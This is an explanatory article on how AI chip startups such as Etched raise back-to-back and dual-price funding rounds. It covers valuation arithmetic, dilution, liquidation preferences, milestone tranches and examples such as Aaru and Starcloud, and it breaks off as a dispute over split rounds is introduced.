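# Back-to-back funding rounds at rising valuations in AI chip startups

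## What does a funding round's valuation measure?

Back-to-back funding rounds are separate sales of new shares that a private company closes within weeks or a few months of each other. Some startups that design chips for artificial intelligence (AI) have raised money this way, at prices that climbed steeply from one sale to the next. A recent example is Etched, of San Jose, California, whose valuation was $5 billion in December 2025, $10.3 billion on 23 July 2026 and $21 billion 26 days later, according to The Next Web's *Etched raises $700M at a $21B valuation led by Jane Street*. Each figure is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares, not a price that somebody paid for the company. The calculation ignores differences between the shares.

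### The companies and their investors

Etched set out to design chips for specific AI models and later turned to chips that can run many kinds of model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). The chips are for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Etched sells them in complete racks, which Sacra's company profile, *Etched*, describes as combining custom chips, liquid cooling and software. Fractile and SambaNova also sell complete racks, and d-Matrix bought a data-center business to help it build them, according to Sacra's *Etched Must Become Default Rack*. Etched (2026) announced in August that it had shipped its first rack in July, to the trading firm Jane Street. Until then it had delivered nothing to a customer and relied on investors' money.

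Much of this money comes from venture funds, which pool the savings of pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families to buy shares in young private companies. A fund earns its return when another firm buys the company or when the company lists its shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). In a priced round, the company issues new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price per share. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually buys the largest part, and the others join on those terms. Some rounds have two prices, as discussed later. The first sizeable rounds are usually called seed, Series A, Series B and so on, with the letters assigned by order rather than size.

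### Pre-money, post-money and step-up

Every priced round produces two valuations:

- pre-money valuation = price per share × all shares before the round
- post-money valuation = price per share × all shares after the round = pre-money valuation + new money

The valuation a company announces is usually the post-money figure. "All shares" normally means the fully diluted count, which includes employees' stock options and options the company has set aside but not yet granted.

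A hypothetical company has 100 million shares. Founders and employees hold 80 million, and Series A investors hold the other 20 million, which they bought at $1.00 each, so the Series A post-money valuation was $100 million. The company now raises $50 million by selling 25 million new Series B shares at $2.00 each. Its pre-money valuation is $200 million, and its post-money valuation is $250 million.

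| Holder | Shares before | Share of company | Shares after | Share of company | Value at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | 80m | 80% | 80m | 64% | $160m |
| Series A investors | 20m | 20% | 20m | 16% | $40m |
| Series B investors | none | 0% | 25m | 20% | $50m |
| Total | 100m | 100% | 125m | 100% | $250m |

The founders and employees sold nothing, yet their part of the company fell from 80 to 64 percent. This is dilution, and its size follows from the round:

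- dilution = new shares ÷ all shares after the round = new money ÷ post-money valuation

The new shares make up 20 percent of the company after this round, so each earlier holder keeps four-fifths of their previous percentage. Because the share price doubled, the founders' and employees' smaller stakes are still worth twice as much on paper as before.

The step-up measures how far the price itself has moved:

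- step-up = new price per share ÷ old price per share = new pre-money valuation ÷ old post-money valuation

The second form works because both valuations cover the same 100 million shares. In the example, the step-up is $200 million ÷ $100 million, or 2.0. Dividing one headline by the other gives 2.5, which is too high because $50 million of the new headline is cash the new investors paid in. A company with a $100 million valuation could sell $100 million of shares at an unchanged price and announce that its valuation had doubled. Multiplying the ratio of headlines by the fraction of the company that the new investors did not buy gives the correct step-up, 2.5 × 0.8 = 2.0.

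The share price rises by less if the company creates more shares between rounds, for instance by enlarging its employee option pool, because the same pre-money valuation is divided among more shares. Ten million extra options before the Series B would have cut the share price to about $1.82 at a $200 million pre-money valuation.

Startup statistics often report the ratio between the headline valuations of two rounds. Walker (2025), in *Seed to Series A Valuation Step-Up Is About 2.5x*, used data on 9,184 Series A rounds by customers of Carta, a company that keeps startups' share records. Comparing post-money valuations, he found a median increase from seed to Series A of 2.5 times, and 3.5 times for AI companies. If the Series A investors bought a fifth of the company, a 2.5-fold increase would mean that the share price only doubled.

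Correcting for new money barely changes the figures for Etched. *Partnering with Etched*, the announcement by lead investor Sequoia Capital, gives $300 million at a $10 billion pre-money valuation for the July round, and Sacra describes December's $5 billion as post-money. With no new shares issued between the rounds, the step-up was 2.0, compared with a headline ratio of 2.06. For August it was 1.97 if the $21 billion includes the $700 million of new money, and 2.04 if it does not. New cash therefore explains almost none of the rise. Investors agreed to pay about twice as much per share in July as in December, and about twice as much in August as in July.

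### Who gets paid first

The investors probably bought a better share than the founders own. Founders and employees usually hold common stock, while venture investors in the United States almost always take convertible preferred stock, which carries extra rights. Bartlett (2015), in *A Founder's Guide to Unicorn Creation*, cites a study in which 95 percent of financings used convertible preferred stock. Its rights include vetoes over some corporate decisions, protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price, and a liquidation preference. The liquidation preference gives preferred holders a set amount before common holders get anything when somebody buys the company or it winds up. Bartlett compares this to the repayment of principal on a loan.

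The standard amount is the price the investor paid, or "1X". An investor with ordinary terms can either take her money back or convert her preferred shares into common shares and divide the proceeds with everyone else. She converts when the company has done well enough for that to pay more.

If both series in the invented company have a 1X preference and rank equally, the division depends on the sale price as follows.

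| Sale price | Series B receives | Series A receives | Common receives | Per common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250m | $50m | $40m | $160m | $2.00 |
| $150m | $50m | $20m | $80m | $1.00 |
| $100m | $50m | $20m | $30m | $0.38 |
| $70m | $50m | $20m | nothing | $0.00 |
| $35m | $25m | $10m | nothing | $0.00 |

At $100 million, the sale price is 60 percent below the headline valuation. The Series B investors lose nothing, while the common holders lose 81 percent of their shares' headline value. If everyone had held common stock, each share would have sold for $0.80, and the founders and employees would have received $64 million instead of $30 million.

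A Series B share is worth more than a common share because it pays at least as much in any sale and more when the sale price is low. Yet the post-money formula applies the Series B price to all 125 million shares. A buyer of the whole company has no reason to value it this way, because the buyer gets the business and the preferences only determine how the sellers split the money.

### How large the overstatement is

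Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, adjusted for share terms to estimate the fair value of 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. Post-money valuations exceeded these estimates by 48 percent on average, and by more than 100 percent at 14 companies. The estimated fair value was below $1 billion for 65 of the 135 companies.

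Their method is option pricing run backwards. A preferred share resembles an option, since its holder keeps the gains and avoids part of the losses. Normally an analyst starts from the value of a company and works out the price of an option on it. Here the price of the newest share is known and the value of the company is not. If investors put in an amount *I* at a post-money valuation *P*, and somebody later buys the company for *X*, then with a single class of preferred stock they receive

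max { (*I* ÷ *P*) × *X*, min (*I*, *X*) }

The first term is the investors' share of the company's value after conversion, and the second is their money back, or as much of it as the company can repay. In the working-paper version of their study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) modeled the company's value as moving randomly, with a volatility of 90 percent a year, until the company is sold, goes public or fails, on average four years after the round. They then solved for the starting value at which the investors' expected payoff, discounted to the present, equals the amount they invested.

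A typical unicorn that raises $100 million at a $1 billion post-money valuation on standard terms is worth $771 million, so the post-money valuation overstates its value by 30 percent. The overstatement would be 23 percent if the share count excluded ungranted options. The following results show the effect of changing one of the new investors' terms at a time.

| Term given to the new investors | Headline above fair value |
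|---|---|
| Standard 1X preference | 30% |
| Repayment before all other investors (seniority) | 36% |
| Money back plus a part of the rest (participation) | 53% |
| Veto over an IPO below the price they paid | 55% |
| Extra shares if the IPO price is below what they paid (ratchet) | 56% |
| Double their money back in a sale (2X preference) | 94% |

The 2X preference has the largest effect in the table, but only eight of the 135 companies had given their latest investors more than 1X. Terms that apply in an IPO were more common. In the final version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev found guaranteed IPO returns at 15 percent of companies and vetoes over low-priced IPOs at 24 percent. Bartlett concluded that accepting a stronger preference in exchange for a higher valuation generally leaves founders worse off than a lower valuation on standard terms, which might explain why the extreme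 terms are rare. He attributes inflated valuations mainly to investors' habit of calculating the price as if they were buying common stock, when they receive preferred.

In October 2014 the payments company Square sold Series E shares at $15.46 each, a price that valued its 388 million shares at $6 billion. The buyers had first claim to their money back in a sale, and a ratchet promised them at least $18.56 worth of stock per share in an IPO. Gornall and Strebulaev estimated the company's fair value at $2.2 billion and a common share's at $5.62. Thirteen months after the round, Square went public at $9 a share, and the Series E holders received $93 million in extra shares.

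However, most of these rights vanish when a company goes public. Preferred stock usually converts into common stock automatically in an IPO above an agreed size, even if that leaves its holders worse off. In the invented company, an IPO that valued the existing shares at $100 million would make each share worth $0.80, and the Series B investors would lose 60 percent. For the median company in the sample of 135 contracts, the latest investors would recover everything in a sale at half the headline valuation but lose 45 percent in an IPO at the same price. Successful companies tend to go public, so the preference may never matter for them, and Gornall and Strebulaev observe that investors had seldom needed these protections.

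The reply reduces the estimated overstatement but doesn't eliminate it. Their model already allows for automatic conversion, with about a 65 percent chance that a $1 billion exit is an IPO. The median overstatement fell from 37 to 23 percent when they assumed that companies always choose between a sale and an IPO to suit the common holders, an assumption they call unrealistic. Ratchets and vetoes are also designed to protect investors in a disappointing IPO.

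The reply is strongest for very large companies, which are more likely to exit through an IPO. Palantir at $20.5 billion, Pinterest at $11.4 billion and Dropbox at $10.4 billion had given their latest investors none of the major protections, and their headline valuations were 15 to 21 percent above the estimates. An AI chip startup with a valuation in that range and ordinary terms would probably look similar, but not if its investors could veto a low-priced IPO. Hypothetically adding that veto to the terms of the ten most valuable private companies in the sample raised their average overstatement from 23 to 70 percent.

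All of these estimates assume that the newest investors paid a fair price. The method adjusts for the terms of the shares but cannot detect whether investors misjudged the business. Snap's preferred stock had no liquidation preference, and its headline valuation was only 5 percent above the estimate. Yet within about five months of its March 2017 IPO, its shares were 23 percent below the offering price, according to Fortune's *Many of Those Billion-Dollar Startups You Hear So Much About* (2017). When investors buy only 3 percent of a company, as in Etched's July sale, the valuation also reflects only those buyers' opinions.

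Terms matter most for a *rising* valuation when they change between rounds, because the two prices are then for shares with different rights. SpaceX sold shares at $3.00 in March 2007 and at $3.88 in August 2008, after its third failed launch and in a falling stock market. The later buyers had a senior claim to twice their money in a sale. The post-money valuation rose by 36 percent, while Gornall and Strebulaev's estimate of the company's value fell by 67 percent. An outsider who saw only the two prices would have wrongly concluded that the company had become more valuable. Gornall and Strebulaev do not accuse SpaceX of inflating its valuation, and money was hard to raise in 2008. The terms were in the certificates of incorporation that companies file with the state, and extracting them for the 135 companies took three lawyers and three law students.

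## How do separate rounds a few weeks apart work?

Etched negotiated its two most recent rounds at the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 July 2026, six days before Etched announced the round valuing it at $10.3 billion, that the company was also in talks for a round at about $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Chip Startup Etched Eyes $20 Billion Valuation* (2026). Jane Street was leading the $20 billion round and neither deal had closed, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's New AI Rival Could Reportedly Be Worth $20 Billion*, which draws on the same report. The 26 days between the two announcements are therefore a poor measure of how quickly investors changed their view of the company.

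The Journal described back-to-back rounds as increasingly common in Silicon Valley and as a sign of companies' bargaining power over investors competing for a stake.

### Etched's three rounds

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $500m | $300m | $700m |
| Headline valuation | $5bn | $10.3bn | $21bn |
| Lead investor | Stripes | Sequoia Capital | Jane Street |
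| State of the chip | Not yet back from the factory | Working, in tests with customers | Working, in use at Jane Street |
| Announced customer contracts | None | Over $1bn | Over $1bn |
| Announced deliveries | None | None | First rack, to Jane Street |

Etched's December round became public in January, when SiliconANGLE's *AI chip unicorns Etched.ai and Cerebras Systems get big funding boost* (2026) reported that the company had raised $500 million at a valuation of more than $5 billion. Etched gave its own account on 30 June, when it came out of "stealth", the period in which a startup avoids publicity. Its *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes four unannounced financings totalling $800 million, of which December's was the latest and by far the largest.

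Etched's press release of the same day lists the investors in those financings together, so an outsider can't tell who bought in December. The investors include Peter Thiel, four trading firms (Jane Street, Hudson River Trading, Jump Trading and Two Sigma) and VentureTech Alliance, whose investment Etched links to its partnership with the chip manufacturer TSMC. The December investors took a larger technical risk than the later ones, because the first chips didn't come back from TSMC until 2026.

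By the July round, Etched had a working chip and more than $1 billion in signed customer contracts. It had also started making "hundreds of millions of dollars worth" of its systems, according to Etched's *Accelerating Inference* (2026). Sequoia led the round, and the other investors were the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Jane Street, Diffusion, Argo and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix.

In August, Etched's *From Zero to One* (2026) listed 14 investors. Nine had appeared in the company's earlier announcements: Jane Street, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Thiel, Stripes, Primary, Positive Sum, Diffusion and Argo. The other five, Kleiner Perkins, Tiger Global, Bain Capital Ventures, Neo and Blackstone, had not. The list did not include SK Hynix, which had invested in July.

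Etched put its total funding at $1.9 billion in August. The two summer rounds and the $800 million of unannounced financings add up to only $1.8 billion. The difference is probably the $120 million Series A, which would not be part of the $800 million because Etched announced it in 2024.

Nvidia was probably not among the investors, although SiliconANGLE reported in August that it had backed the July round. Nvidia is missing from Etched's list of July buyers, from Sequoia's announcement and from the longer list of past investors that Etched published in August. It is also missing from SiliconANGLE's own report on the day of the July round, *AI chip startup Etched more than doubles valuation to $10.3B* (2026). These lists may be incomplete, but Etched publicized SK Hynix's investment and would have had little reason to conceal one from Nvidia, its competitor. The mistake might come from *Announcing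 Etched's Series C, led by Sequoia at $10.3B* (Schechter and Lorenzi, 2026), which welcomed Sequoia as "one of Nvidia's earliest institutional investors".

### What was new in August

Between December and July, Etched went from a design to a working chip with customers waiting for it. Much less changed publicly between July and August. The announced contracts stayed at "more than $1 billion". The new facts were that Etched had shipped its first rack in July and that Jane Street had tested the chip and was "pleased with the early results".

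The delivery probably came too late to explain the higher price. Schechter and Lorenzi work at Primary, a venture firm that has joined every Etched round since it first invested. On 23 July they still wrote that the first racks were "expected to ship this summer". If their information was current, the rack shipped in the last days of July, at least six days after the Journal reported talks at $20 billion. The delivery may have helped close the deal, but investors were discussing roughly the final price before the rack shipped.

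Jane Street's tests are a better candidate. Etched said the firm led the round after testing the hardware, but didn't say when the tests took place. If they were in June or early July, Jane Street knew something about the chip that the public learned only in August. But Sequoia had information of its own. Its partners had looked at the chip designs at Etched's headquarters, and Sequoia Capital wrote in July that Etched had its first cluster of chips running a range of AI models within 40 days. Public information doesn't explain the doubling in valuation between the two deals, and private information explains it only if Jane Street's results were much better than what Sequoia saw.

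### How much ownership the higher price saved

The advantage for the company is less dilution. Suppose Etched had 1 billion shares before the July round. At Sequoia's $10 billion pre-money valuation, each share is worth $10, so $300 million buys 30 million new shares, or 2.9 percent of the company.

If the $21 billion in August is a post-money figure, the pre-money valuation was $20.3 billion. Divided among 1.03 billion shares, this gives a price of $19.71. The $700 million buys 35.5 million shares, or 3.3 percent of the company. The two percentages can't simply be added, because the August sale also dilutes the July buyers. The holders from before July keep

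(1 − 0.029) × (1 − 0.033) = 0.939

of the company, so the two rounds together cost them 6.1 percent. Raising the whole $1 billion at July's price would have taken 100 million new shares and cost them $1 billion ÷ $11 billion, or 9.1 percent. If the $21 billion is instead a pre-money figure, the two rounds cost 6.0 percent, which makes almost no difference.

This saving depends on the second price, which a company usually doesn't know when it makes the first sale. The table keeps the July round as it was and changes only the price at which the company sells the other $700 million of shares.

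| Price per share in the second round | New shares in both rounds | Dilution of earlier holders |
|---|---|---|
| $19.71 (Etched) | 65.5m | 6.1% |
| $15.00 | 76.7m | 7.1% |
| $10.00 (no change) | 100.0m | 9.1% |
| $5.00 | 170.0m | 14.5% |

If the share price hasn't changed by the second round, the company gains nothing by splitting the sale and has gone without $700 million in the meantime. It is worse off than if it had taken all the money at once if the price has fallen, and it might also find no buyers. A software company could respond by spending less for a few months, but Etched had already ordered large quantities of hardware, and its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, said in July that it was time "to be aggressive", according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $300M at a $10.3 Billion Valuation* (2026).

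Etched was already discussing a much higher price when it closed the July round, which put it in a better position than most and makes the July sale harder to explain. If it had sold all $1 billion of shares at $19.71, its earlier holders would have given up 4.8 percent instead of 6.1 percent. The July buyers paid $300 million for shares worth about $591 million at the August price.

There are at least two ordinary reasons to sell anyway. Neither deal had closed, and a nearly finished round is worth more to a company than talks that may collapse. The August price may also have depended on the July round, if other investors took Sequoia's decision as a recommendation. In that case Etched could never have raised the whole amount at $19.71, and the comparison with 4.8 percent is too harsh. Neither Etched nor its investors have published anything that shows which reason mattered more.

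### From an offer to a closed round

A second round goes through the same steps as the first, but much of the work is already done.

A separate round often starts with a preemptive offer, in which a fund proposes a price before the company has begun to look for money, hoping to avoid competing with other funds. Winning over a company can take a long time. Sequoia had met Etched's Uberti in 2023, when the founders were Harvard students looking for seed money, and did not invest. The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders* reports that the firm "mounted an all-out charm offensive" before and during the Series C. Etched's co-founder Robert Wachen flew with Pat Grady, one of Sequoia's two leaders, and visited another partner at home. Alfred Lin, the other leader, then took a group of partners to San Jose. A company in this much demand can keep talking to the funds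 that missed one round, and those funds are the natural investors in the next.

The lead investor and the company then agree on a term sheet, a short document that sets the price and the main rights. It usually includes a no-shop clause, which bars the company from seeking other offers for some weeks. Two rounds can overlap only if the first lead investor leaves this clause out, makes an exception or agrees to the other talks. Sequoia very likely knew about the $20 billion talks by the time its round closed, since the Journal had reported them. It had no reason to object to a price that would double the value of its shares.

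Investors next carry out due diligence, checking the technology, customers, contracts and accounts. This is normally slow, and a quick second round is careless if investors skip it. The August investors already knew Etched by late July. Jane Street owned shares and had tested the hardware. Mamoon Hamid (2026), a partner at Kleiner Perkins, wrote in *Etched: The Inference System for the AI Economy* that he had spent a lot of time with the team "over the past few months" and had sat in Paris coffee shops with Wachen talking to potential customers. The legal and financial documents prepared for Sequoia would also have needed only an update. Smaller investors generally rely on the lead's checks, so their participation is weaker evidence that they examined the chip.

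Existing investors usually have a contractual pro rata right, which lets them buy enough shares in a new round to keep their percentage of the company. An investor who put $100 million into Etched in July owned 0.97 percent and could keep that percentage in August by buying 0.97 percent of the new shares, for $6.8 million. The amount is small because the August round sold only a thirtieth of the company. Etched did not publish how much each investor put in, so the nine earlier investors who returned in August may have made large new investments or only small payments of this kind.

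These rights can slow a round because the company has to notify the holders and give them time to decide, often around 20 days. That would take up most of the 26 days between Etched's announcements. Companies avoid the delay by asking a majority of the holders to waive the notice for everyone, or by closing first and letting the holders buy their part afterwards. The rights also leave fewer shares for new investors, so a company that wants to bring some in may ask existing investors to buy less than their rights allow.

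The company also needs a new series of preferred stock, even if every right is the same as in the previous round. In the example with 1 billion shares, a July buyer's liquidation preference is $10.00 per share and an August buyer's is $19.71, and one series cannot have both. To create the new series, the company amends its certificate of incorporation, which the board and the shareholders have to approve. The preferred holders, who since July would have included Sequoia, usually vote separately as well. If everyone agrees, they can sign written consents within a day.

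A higher price makes agreement easy, because existing shares gain value on paper and the protections against a lower price aren't triggered. But the new round also increases the claims that rank ahead of the founders' and employees' common stock. If all of Etched's investors have standard 1X liquidation preferences, the August round raised those claims from about $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion, which is still less than a tenth of the headline valuation.

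### How unusual the timing is

The usual advice to startups is to expect a new round every 18 to 24 months, according to Walker (2026) in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*. In Carta's data on 9,843 rounds by US startups, the median time from seed to Series A was 1.9 years in the last quarter of 2025. Only 15 percent of the companies that raised a Series A in the first ten months of 2025 did so within a year of their seed round, while 39 percent took three years or more, according to Walker (2025) in *Ignore Headlines About Startups Raising A Rounds in Six Months*.

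Later rounds have been further apart. At the end of 2024, the median was 2.5 years from Series A to Series B and 2.4 years from Series B to Series C, according to Carta figures in SaaStr's *The Average Time From Seed to Series A Has Hit 2.2 Years*. Crowdfund Insider's *Private Markets Update* (2025) reported that the median from Series A to Series B had grown to 2.9 years by the second quarter of 2025. Walker describes the medians as now "dropping fast", so the current figures for later rounds are probably lower. These medians leave out companies that never raised again, so the typical startup's prospects are worse than they suggest.

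Etched took about seven months from its December round to its Series C, and then 26 days to the next announcement. That short second gap stands out more than the size of the valuation increases. Etched's two step-ups were each about 2.0. The median step-up in 2026 was 2.2 for AI companies and 1.6 for others, according to PitchBook data in The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

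Ricursive Intelligence, which develops AI for designing chips, raised its two rounds nearly as quickly, with a far larger increase in valuation. It raised $35 million at a valuation of $750 million and then, within two months of its launch, $300 million at $4 billion. If both figures are post-money, the share price rose 4.9-fold and the two rounds together diluted the original shareholders by 11.8 percent. Raising the same $335 million at the first price would have diluted them by 31.9 percent. No investor is known to have offered that much money at the first price, so the founders may not have had that option. Still, the example shows why a company that expects its valuation to rise steeply would keep its first round small.

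Upscale AI, which makes networking chips that connect AI processors, spaced its rounds further apart. It raised $100 million in September 2025, $200 million in January 2026 and a third round in June. The gaps of four and five months are short by Carta's figures, but they give a company time to hire engineers, finish part of a design or sign a customer between one valuation and the next.

Tenstorrent, an AI chip designer that also licenses its designs to other companies, raised $693 million in December 2024 and held its next round in October 2026. That 22-month gap is within the range Walker calls standard, though it is long compared with the other three companies' gaps. Tenstorrent's only 2024 round raised almost as much as Etched's August round.

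## How can one round be split into parts with different prices?

A company can also sell shares at two prices within what is effectively a single round. The lead investor buys at a low price, and a few days or weeks later other investors, often together with the lead, pay a much higher one. This dual-price round lets the company accept a low offer from the investor it most wants and still announce a high valuation. Investors call each part a tranche, but they also use that word for an older arrangement, the milestone tranche, in which an investor commits now to buy more shares later, usually at today's price, if the company meets a stated condition. Milestone tranches protect investors against a company that makes no progress.

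### Payments that depend on a milestone

Suppose a chip startup agrees to sell an investor $60 million of new shares at $2.00 each. The investor pays $20 million at signing, $20 million at tape-out, when the company sends its finished design to the factory, and $20 million when the chip works. The company can announce a $60 million round although it has received only a third of the money.

If the company reaches the milestone, the investor has a contractual duty to pay the rest, as Bienz and Hirsch (2005) explain in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*. The investor can stop only if the company misses the milestone, and then pays nothing more unless both sides agree on new terms. When rounds are negotiated separately, an investor can stop after any round and for any reason.

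In return for this certainty, the company gives up more shares when things go well. If its shares would sell for $5.00 after the tape-out, the second $20 million still buys 10 million of them instead of 4 million. Some contracts also let the investor waive a missed milestone and buy at the old price, which is a cheap way to bet on a recovery.

Bienz and Hirsch list revenue, patent filings and prototypes as typical conditions. For a chip company, the natural conditions are a tape-out, working silicon and a first customer, and each needs a more exact definition than its name alone provides. Chip startups rarely publish these contracts, so the following entries are illustrations.

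| Condition | What the contract should define | How a company could meet it without real progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | The design's features and the manufacturing process | Send an unfinished design to the factory to make the date |
| Working silicon | Speed, power use and error rate on named AI models, and who measures them | Test hand-picked chips on favorable models |
| First customer | Size of the order, payment and rights to cancel | Sign a trial order, or sell to one of its own investors |

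The contract should specify whether a sale to an investor counts. Such a sale can be genuine, as when Etched's first rack went to Jane Street, which already owned shares in Etched.

Bienz and Hirsch cite theoretical work by Cornelli and Yosha on "window dressing", in which founders who fear losing their funding manipulate the information that investors see. A chip company that tapes out before its design is ready in order to collect a payment may have to spend the money on a respin, a corrected version of the chip.

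An honest company can also miss a milestone. The factory may deliver late, or customers' needs may change, forcing the company to choose between building a better chip and building the one its next payment depends on. If it misses the milestone, it loses the money when it most needs it and has to negotiate with an investor who knows this. Other investors will want to know why the existing one declined to pay.

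Bienz and Hirsch studied the contracts for 464 financing rounds at 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004. They counted milestone financing only where at least a fifth of the money depended on conditions. When investors paid in stages, they used milestones alone in 17 percent of financings, milestones combined with later rounds in 24 percent, and only separate rounds in 59 percent. Milestones appeared in 14 percent of staged financings before 1998 and in 53 percent after 2000, when the technology boom had ended. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examined 213 investments in 119 companies in the United States and also found that investors' rights often depended on stated conditions.

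Bienz and Hirsch conclude that milestones are more likely when both sides expect the founder to have little bargaining power later. If this still holds, an AI chip startup that several funds are competing to finance will probably have few or no milestone conditions in its round. But the evidence is old and comes from Germany, and no comparable count exists for AI chip companies.

### Why investors pay in stages

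Paying everything at the start would avoid this drafting. Roth (2018) models the choice in *Flexibility Versus Agency*. More money up front makes the project cheaper to carry out, but the investor gives up the value of waiting for information and exposes more money to agency problems (conflicts between the founder's interests and the investor's). For example, the founder of a chip company might keep working on a design that competitors have overtaken because she would lose the company if she abandoned it.

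*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) tested whether investors respond to such conflicts. Gompers expected the conflicts to be most costly when a company's assets are intangible and have few other uses, and when much of its value lies in future growth. He predicted that investors would check on such companies more often by financing them for shorter periods. In a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms, investors did monitor more often in industries with a smaller proportion of tangible assets, a higher market value relative to book value and heavier research spending. They also kept the option to abandon companies that had little chance of going public.

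A startup designing its first chip fits this description well. It owns little besides the design, spends most of its money on engineers and has a valuation far above the book value of its assets. Gompers's results therefore predict short stages. Short gaps between rounds can also come from investors competing to put in more money, so they aren't always a sign of caution.

In *Staged Financing*, Neher (1999) explains why even a profitable project may be impossible to finance all at once. A founder can't credibly promise to stay on the agreed terms after the investor's money is spent. Suppose an investor puts $20 million into a chip project that would be worth $50 million when finished but only $5 million without the founder. Once the money is spent, the founder can threaten to leave unless the investor accepts a smaller stake. The investor is better off accepting any stake worth more than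 $5 million. An investor who foresees this won't put in the $20 million, so the project goes unfunded.

Paying in stages reduces the problem because the founder's knowledge gradually becomes part of the company. After a first payment of $5 million, the company may have a documented design that another engineer could finish. The founder's departure would then do less damage, and the design serves as collateral for the next payment. Founders' contracts typically also assign inventions to the company and make founders earn their shares over several years, which weakens the threat to leave but can't force them to finish a chip.

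Investors can make the same kind of threat. A founder who is running out of money and can't raise more elsewhere may have to accept whatever the existing investor offers. Bienz and Hirsch point out that a milestone contract prevents this by fixing the terms in advance, so it protects the founder as well as the investor. A founder with several other funds ready to invest doesn't need this protection and would rather negotiate a new price.

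All of these arguments require time to pass between payments, so that investors can learn something or the company can build something. They can't explain why two investors pay very different prices in the same week.

### Two prices in one week

A hypothetical startup has 420 million shares. Its lead investor buys $30 million of new shares at a post-money valuation of $450 million. A few days later, the company sells another $20 million of shares at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and the lead buys $5 million of them.

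| | Cheap part | Expensive part | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $30m | $20m | $50m |
| Price per share | $1.00 | $2.18 | $1.28 (average) |
| New shares | 30.0m | 9.2m | 39.2m |
| Lead's payment | $30m | $5m | $35m |
| Lead's shares | 30.0m | 2.3m | 32.3m |

The lead investor pays $35 million for 32.3 million shares, an average of $1.08 each. At that price, the 459.2 million shares that exist after the round are worth about $498 million. The company announces a valuation of $1 billion and can truthfully say that the lead took part at that valuation.

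The average price across all investors gives a valuation of $586 million, which Lynch (2026) calls the blended valuation in *The Illusion of the $1B Unicorn*. The company would have had this headline valuation if it had sold the same number of shares for the same $50 million at a single price. Splitting the round raises the headline by 71 percent, but the earlier holders, including the founders, give up 8.5 percent of the company either way.

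The comparison assumes that the lead investor would have accepted $1.28, which is 18 percent more than it paid on average. If the lead would have refused, the founders benefited from the split, because they kept the lead without selling all the shares at its price. But the headline valuation would be the same if the higher-priced part had raised only $1 million, because it depends on the last price and hardly at all on how many shares the company sold at that price.

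Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*, by a startup financing lawyer at the firm, says the higher-priced part typically closes three to eight weeks after the lower-priced one. It considers the higher price defensible if something important happened in between, such as a major partnership, a successful product release or new customer commitments. This is a sensible test, but some deals fail it by design. *When Everyone Wants In*, from the law firm Goodwin, describes first financings in which the initial documents already fix the higher valuation for the next part, so later news can't explain the increase.

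Split rounds and back-to-back rounds can be hard to tell apart. Etched negotiated its two summer rounds at the same time, as in a split round, but each had its own lead investor and the company announced both valuations.

### Aaru, Serval and Starcloud

The best-known dual-price rounds are at AI companies that don't make chips. One was at Aaru, which simulates how groups of people will behave, for uses such as market research. The venture firm Redpoint led Aaru's Series A at a valuation of $450 million, while the announced valuation was $1 billion, according to StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Files Not So Confidentially to Go Public*. Redpoint made most of its investment at the lower valuation and could buy more at the higher one, according to Eqvista's *AI startups are selling the same equity at two different prices*. Redpoint's announcement, *A Step Towards Predicting the Future* (Bartlett, Wiener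 and Jomaa, 2026), puts the round at $80 million and gives no valuation.

Serval, which makes AI software for company help desks, sold shares to Sequoia in December 2025 at a valuation below $400 million. Days later it announced another round at a valuation above $1 billion, according to The Currency's *The Fundraising Tactic AI Startups Are Using to Juice Valuations*.

Starcloud, which plans to build data centers in orbit, had the widest gap between prices. In March, Starcloud (2026) put its valuation at $1.1 billion after a $170 million round led by the venture firm Benchmark and the private equity firm EQT. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* cites two people who said that Benchmark alone led the cheaper part, at a $250 million valuation, and that the rest closed days later. If both valuations are post-money, the share price rose between 3.7-fold and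 4.4-fold, depending on how the $170 million was divided.

Starcloud disclosed the split near the end of its press release. It described an initial round led by Benchmark and an extension led by Benchmark and EQT, but gave no price for either. EQT also took part in the initial round, so Benchmark was probably not the only firm to get the lower price.

### How common the practice is

Foley & Lardner and Lynch both report that Carta has counted about 20 such deals within six to twelve months, but neither explains how Carta identified them. Depending on the length of the period, the annual rate is about 20 to 40, and the count can't include companies that keep their records elsewhere. A round can also have two prices without a deal of this kind. Lynch notes that startups often raise early money through agreements that later convert into shares at a discount, so some investors get cheaper shares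 from the same round.

Weston Moyer, managing partner of the venture firm MVP Ventures, gave a much higher estimate. He told Newcomer that about 25 percent of the deals he had seen in recent months had two valuations. Six other early-stage investors gave similar estimates. These are impressions rather than counts, and they come from people who look for the most sought-after startups and probably remember unusual deals more easily.

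Both figures could be roughly right. Carta has data on thousands of rounds, so 20 deals would involve a very small share of the startups it covers, while a large share of the AI startups that famous funds compete for might use two prices. Goodwin places multiple-round structures in "a narrow slice of the market". An AI chip startup with several competing investors would belong to that slice, but none of the published examples is a chip company.

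### The dispute between Foody and Maguire

In 2026, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI-training startup Mercor, wrote on X that within six months he had seen half a dozen rounds in which Sequoia invested in two tranches, and that "everyone pretends they only did the higher valuation". He called this deceptive.

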